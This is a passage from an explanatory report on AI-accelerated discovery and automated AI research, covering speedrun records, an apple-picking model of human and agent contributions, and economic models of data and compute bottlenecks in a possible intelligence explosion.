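The nanoGPT speedrun, which METR used to illustrate its expenditure horizon, provides a longer record of the same kind of work. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 77 records, cutting the time needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy on fixed hardware from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the largest steps was Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, which saved 21%. Developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Among the AI contributions, replacing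 slow code with a faster library call saved 1.2%, and merging two GPU operations saved 0.9%.

People also made many shallow improvements. One record came from upgrading a software library, which saved 8%. But as of April 2026, all the deep ideas that Cunningham and Shetty list had come from people.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, with the harder ones higher up. People can reach every apple, while an AI agent can reach only the lower ones but picks them more cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

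$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples per unit of spending. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can reach. Each unit of spending yields a constant proportion of the apples still within reach, so returns diminish.

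Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the apples ($\lambda$ = 0.6) and picks five times as fast for the money ($r_A$ = 5 and $r_H$ = 1). The first money should go to the agent, because its initial return is 0.6 × 5 = 3, compared with 1 for people. As the low apples run out, the agent's return falls until the two are equal:

$$\lambda r_A e^{-r_A x_A} = r_H\left(\lambda e^{-r_A x_A} + 1 - \lambda\right)$$

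Solving for $x_A$ gives the point at which to switch from the agent to people:

$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A - r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H} = \frac{1}{5}\ln\frac{0.6 \times 4}{0.4 \times 1} = \frac{\ln 6}{5} \approx 0.36$$

The agent should therefore stop after 0.36 units of spending. By then it has picked five-sixths of the apples it can reach, which leaves 0.6/6 + 0.4 = 0.5 of all the apples on the tree. The agent alone could never get that share below 0.4, however much it spent. People working alone would start more slowly but overtake the agent after about 0.9 units.

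In this model, more search by the same agent soon stops being worthwhile. Spending another 0.36 units on it would reduce the share of apples left from 50% to about 42%. Spending the same amount on a new agent that works at the same rate but can reach 80% of the apples would reduce it to 25%. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of models to bring a burst of improvements that soon fades. They very loosely estimate the value of one such burst in early 2026 at a week to a month of skilled human work, and stress that running the agent twice would not double that value.

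The agent also gets further if people have worked on the problem first. If people spend one unit, they leave 37% of the apples, spread evenly from bottom to top. The agent can then remove 60% of those, leaving about 15% of the original apples, compared with 40% if it works alone. This would explain how an agent can beat a human record by starting from it, even though it could not have matched that record from scratch.

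The model separates two kinds of compute that the phrase "compute and search" combines. Test-time compute allows more picking, while training compute may raise the agent's reach. But the model doesn't specify what determines reach, which could also depend on human knowledge. It assumes that people can eventually find everything, and it omits the possibility that one discovery makes others easier, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge.

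Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tests this directly. It had 18 models work autonomously on a version of the speedrun focused on the optimiser, the part of the training code that Muon improved, and measured how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. The 24-hour percentages below are calculated from the scores it lists.

| Model | After 24 hours | Final result | Days of work |
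|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7% | 8% | 3.7 |

Muse Spark gained almost nothing after the first day, as the model predicts for an agent with a short reach. Fable 5 doubled its share, so more search still helped the strongest model a great deal. None of the 18 matched the human record. The comparison is rough because the models used different agent software and ran for different lengths of time, and some runs had not finished.

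### Where discovery sped up

If agents can find improvements this cheaply, the overall pace of discovery should have risen. METR looked for such a rise in its August 2026 survey, treating January 2026 as the likely turning point, and found the clearest acceleration in the discovery of security flaws.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to early or mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 |
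| Firefox | 210 | 342 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 |

AI companies or tools found most of the extra flaws in OpenSSL, but flaws openly credited to AI make up a small share of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. The growth was also weaker for more severe flaws and for those that attackers had used.

Mathematics had accelerated somewhat. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, but proofs the following autumn soon made that count out of date.

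METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series of optimisation records. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. An AI system had cut the record for training a small image classifier by 23%, but humans had made cuts as large before. AI had made five contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, which accounted for a small part of its progress. The record for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia had not improved since October 2023.

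METR suggests four possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent more on finding security flaws. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Language models may be better suited to some problems, either because of their training or because of the problems themselves. AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret, and some public models restrict help with AI development. Finally, some fields keep better records, which makes an acceleration easier to see.

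The apple-picking model offers another explanation. Every program has its own flaws, and experts have never examined most programs closely, so an agent that has found all the flaws it can in one program can move on to the next. An optimisation record is a single tree that specialists have been picking for years. Searching more widely therefore works well for finding flaws but poorly for beating records, even though a computer can score both with little compute.

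### Two records since August

Two of METR's flat series jumped in September and October. The first was the matrix-multiplication exponent, $\omega$. The number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3 and Strassen's has 2.807. By 1990 people had lowered the record to 2.3755, but over the next 34 years they lowered it only to 2.3713.

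OpenAI's model then proved an upper bound below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The fall of 0.121 from the old record was about 50 times the total human improvement since 2010. Doubling the size of the matrices now multiplies the number of operations by about 4.76, compared with 5.17 under the old record.

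AlphaEvolve's step-by-step search had not come close to this. Repeating its 48-multiplication method on ever larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79. The proof of 9/4 instead used a theory that Strassen had developed, and showed that a fast method exists without writing one down. If the proof took about as little compute as OpenAI's average October result, a stronger model mattered more than a very long search.

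On 24 November OpenAI released a proof, with a version in Lean, that no method can do better and the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The record can't be improved further, just as Jones's Hex programs could not improve once they played perfectly. The result concerns very large matrices, so it doesn't determine the best method for small sizes such as 4×4. It also won't make today's GPUs faster, as 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) points out.

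The second jump was in the nanoGPT speedrun. The record had fallen from 84 seconds in April to 39.9 when Brunborg (2026) cut it to 6.7 on 28 October, using the method in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. The method gives the model hints based on short sequences of words retrieved from text, so the model doesn't have to learn all of these patterns itself. This made training six times faster in one step, a larger gain than all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The speedrun still had large gains left, but this result is weaker evidence about AI than the exponent, because Brunborg presents it as his own work.

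Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts sudden jumps after long flat stretches when a stronger agent arrives. But the model is hard to disprove with records alone, because it could explain any stall as agents reaching their limit and any jump as that limit rising. Tests like Prime Intellect's are more useful because they measure how far a given AI model gets before more search stops helping.

Work on the exponent also reversed the order in the apple-picking model, where agents make the easy improvements and people make the hard ones. People had barely improved the record for decades before AI made a large advance. Within four weeks, people had built on it by publishing explicit methods, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026).

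## Automated AI research: is data or compute the limit?

Agents that speed up training code are already doing a small part of AI research. If AI systems take over the rest, each improvement could help produce the next. Forecasters call the extreme outcome an intelligence explosion. In a software-only explosion, better algorithms would drive progress on roughly the hardware that already exists. The first limit on this accelerating progress could be training data, once AI has learned what people know, or the computing power needed to test new ideas.

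### When each step is faster than the last

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with an equation. Leaving compute out for the moment, it is

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} L^{\lambda}$$

$A$ measures how much a company's algorithms get out of a given amount of computing power, $\dot{A}$ is how fast they improve, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is below 1, each doubling of $A$ takes more work than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

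Once AI can do all the research, better algorithms let the same hardware run more AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate then follows

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\phi+\lambda-1}$$

and progress accelerates if $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With $\phi$ at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at 0.9, the second takes 9.1 months and the third 6.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, they take 12.9 and 13.8 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

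Forecasters often combine the two exponents into $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$, which must be greater than 1 for progress to accelerate. It is 1.8 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But these estimates use limited data from years when companies were also adding hardware and training data. The dispute is about whether $r$ would stay above 1 if one of these inputs stopped growing.

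### Davidson's argument about data

Tom Davidson examines whether data is the limit in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes three things a developer can lack. Data quantity means more examples of the same kind, such as extra programming exercises of the same difficulty. Data quality means better demonstrations of the same skills. Data coverage means examples of skills that the existing data doesn't show at all. For instance, a collection of finished financial models doesn't show how anyone built them.

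Davidson worries least about the quantity of data. Better software means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so a shortage of new human text would not stop the loop.

Quality is a bigger problem because of what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, the best training data that can be drawn from human experts and existing human work. Below the ceiling, developers can improve their data by filtering it or by paying for existing expertise. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Above the ceiling, there is no human data to collect, so AI has to construct better examples than any in its training data, by thinking for a long time or by setting itself tasks with checkable results. He thinks this will work, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer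 is easier than solving it, but it takes compute that the developer could have used elsewhere.

The coverage problem, which he calls the paradigm tax, arises when AI invents new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature. The AI can write one, but models need far more examples than people do, and they often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. An AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invents.

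Davidson concludes that both problems slow progress but don't stop it from accelerating. Every new technique starts with no published research about it, and every step above the ceiling requires the AI to make its own data, so he expects the problems to slow each step by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50% longer than it otherwise would, but it would still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

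He is less confident about the period before it. Data on programming is abundant, but there is little on how good researchers decide what to try, and skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer only to a limited extent. Developers might have to build training tasks for most parts of AI research before AI could take it over.

Davidson also expects data to be a small obstacle when AI later learns the rest of the economy's jobs. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience, and by then AI should learn from examples as efficiently as people do. This partly answers Lee's argument about slow real-world trials. However, AI could learn from the recordings only what people already do, not whether an untested drug works.

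### A constant handicap or a growing one

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. Suppose three successive steps would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months without data problems.

| Step | No data problem (months) | Every step 50% longer | Handicap multiplies by 1.5 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| Third | 6.75 | 10.1 | 22.8 |

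Each step is shorter than the last as long as the handicap grows by a factor of less than $1/0.75$, or about 1.33, per step. Progress therefore still accelerates if the handicap is constant, but slows down if it multiplies by 1.5 each time.

There are reasons to expect it to grow. The first technique that AI invents may differ from the Transformer in only one respect, so most of the human literature would still help. After several more inventions, that literature might be nearly useless. Checking ideas could also get harder, because bigger ideas may need longer experiments.

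But AI would also get better at making data and learning from it. In his more detailed discussion, Davidson says the paradigm tax disappears once AI can master a concept from a few examples. The handicap would then shrink, and the later steps would speed up more than in the middle column.

The evidence from games mildly supports Davidson's view. AlphaGo Zero and Stockfish kept improving far above human level while learning from positions that programs had played or scored. However strong these programs became, using the rules to determine the winner still took almost no computation. Parts of AI research have a similar check, such as the time it takes to train a model to a fixed accuracy, but choosing a research direction has no such check.

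Models are still weakest at this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can't tell a good research plan from a bad one, thinking for longer won't reliably produce better training examples than the human ones.

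Davidson suggests another test, which is to check whether progress has slowed in the many areas where training data is already close to the human-quality ceiling. If it hasn't, the handicap is probably small. That would be good evidence about the handicap's size at the start, but it can't show whether the handicap will grow, because the last two columns of the table are identical at the first step and AI research has not gone beyond that step.

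### Can extra research labour replace compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three kinds of compute that can run short: compute for training the final model, for experiments and for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu studied compute for experiments, asking whether a company with a hundred times as many researchers but no more hardware for testing their ideas would make much more progress.

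They replace $L$ in the first equation with research effort $F$, which combines labour with compute for experiments, $K$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of compute, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows, with $\gamma$ at 0.5 and compute fixed at 1.

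| Research labour | Research effort if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Research effort if $\sigma$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, which in this example is 2 however many researchers there are. A software-only explosion would then require $\phi$ to be greater than 1, meaning that improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the original condition applies and an explosion is possible.

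To estimate $\sigma$, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies raised compute per employee by more than 1% for each 1% fall in its relative price, $\sigma$ is above 1, which means compute and labour are substitutes.

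The first version of the estimate counts raw compute and gives 2.58. On that figure, labour could replace compute quite easily, perhaps because careful researchers choose better experiments and run smaller ones.

The second version counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. If a company has ten times as much compute for research but its largest models also take ten times as much to train, it can't run any more of these experiments than before. This version's estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

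Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data. But accounting for the size of the largest models changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

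The second version also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the same hardware would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Jones could predict results on larger Hex boards from results on smaller ones, and Khatri and colleagues could predict the second half of a long training run from the first. Such predictions work only for improvements that behave predictably as models grow.

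### Improvements that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from better algorithms depend on the amount of compute used. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers without the improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs, an older type of network, at different compute levels. Some gains depended on scale, especially the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

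Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one in small models and a tenth as much in models a thousand times larger. A company that builds only small models will see a twofold improvement and would have to build the larger ones to see the tenfold improvement. Researchers looking back may credit the whole tenfold gain to the algorithm, although part of it required more hardware.

Dependence on compute is a serious problem for a software-only explosion. Davidson's Forethought essay suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve $r$. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of $r$, 1.2 to 1.9, would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the level needed for acceleration. Davidson is optimistic about data, but he agrees that limited compute could block an explosion.

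Better data may account for another part of the measured progress. If a developer filters bad text out of a training set and the next model reaches the same score with less compute, the saving looks like a better algorithm. Davidson thinks a large fraction of the measured gains could have come from better data. Forecasts based on those gains would then be too aggressive, because improving data gets harder above the human-quality ceiling. He again replies that developers have already come close to the ceiling in many areas, apparently without a large slowdown.

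### What AI can do on research tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals first attempt the tasks, and METR uses their times to measure each task's difficulty. AI agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts their success rate from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

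*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached about an hour in March 2025. They now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which METR needed because its old set was unreliable above 16 hours. Models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

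The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that also applies to the new tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could be between 12 and 62 hours.

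*METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier update, attributed much of the recent pace of growth to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The slowdown had not begun by November 2026, when growth was still tenfold a year, but the prediction also covers 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates faster progress to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but notes that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The speedup is hard to credit to compute or data alone, because the new training method used more compute and also created a source of data that did not depend on human solutions.

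METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score. It shows that a newer model can make researchers more productive, but not whether the newer model was better because of extra compute, better data or better algorithms.

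### The acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day to its systems as in 2024, because Claude writes much of it. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

METR had much better access for its own study, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration,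 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

These numbers are uncertain and cover only well-specified tasks. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI.

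If the estimate is right, AI must have raised researchers' productivity by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that software is only one source of progress. Suppose software and training compute had each contributed half of the old growth. With growth in compute unchanged, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, with research effort proportional to

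$$L^{0.5}K^{0.5}$$

With experimental compute unchanged, doubling research effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is now needed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

The calculation assumes a $\sigma$ of 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. With the $\sigma$ of 0.5 in the earlier table, extra labour alone could never have tripled research effort. This is why Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the observed acceleration rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and he is only moderately more confident than before that an explosion will happen.

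Davidson assumes that growth in compute did not accelerate, whereas Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong reason to give them more hardware for experiments. METR's finding on training compute doesn't exclude this, because a company can increase its experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

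$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

If labour and compute both tripled, software progress would also triple, with 55% of the acceleration due to labour and 45% to compute. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI labour a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The acceleration would then be much weaker evidence that labour can replace compute.

AI research also still needs people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which AI does a growing share of research tasks, but the tasks depend on one another, so those that only people can do hold back the rest. This model excludes experimental and training compute, so it can't show which bottleneck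 comes first.

Forecasters have nevertheless changed their expectations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given that much acceleration a probability below 4% for November 2026. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

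This evidence doesn't separate the effects of data, compute and labour, because all three go into making a better model. Anthropic's AI researchers got better as the company used more compute, changed its training methods and probably improved its data, and they then helped with the next round of changes. A cleaner test would give two teams the same fixed hardware for experiments and training, give one of them a stronger AI model, and follow both through several generations of models. No company is known to have done this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does and how developers divide their compute. If those figures separated compute for experiments from compute for training, outsiders could at least check whether research compute grew along with AI labour.
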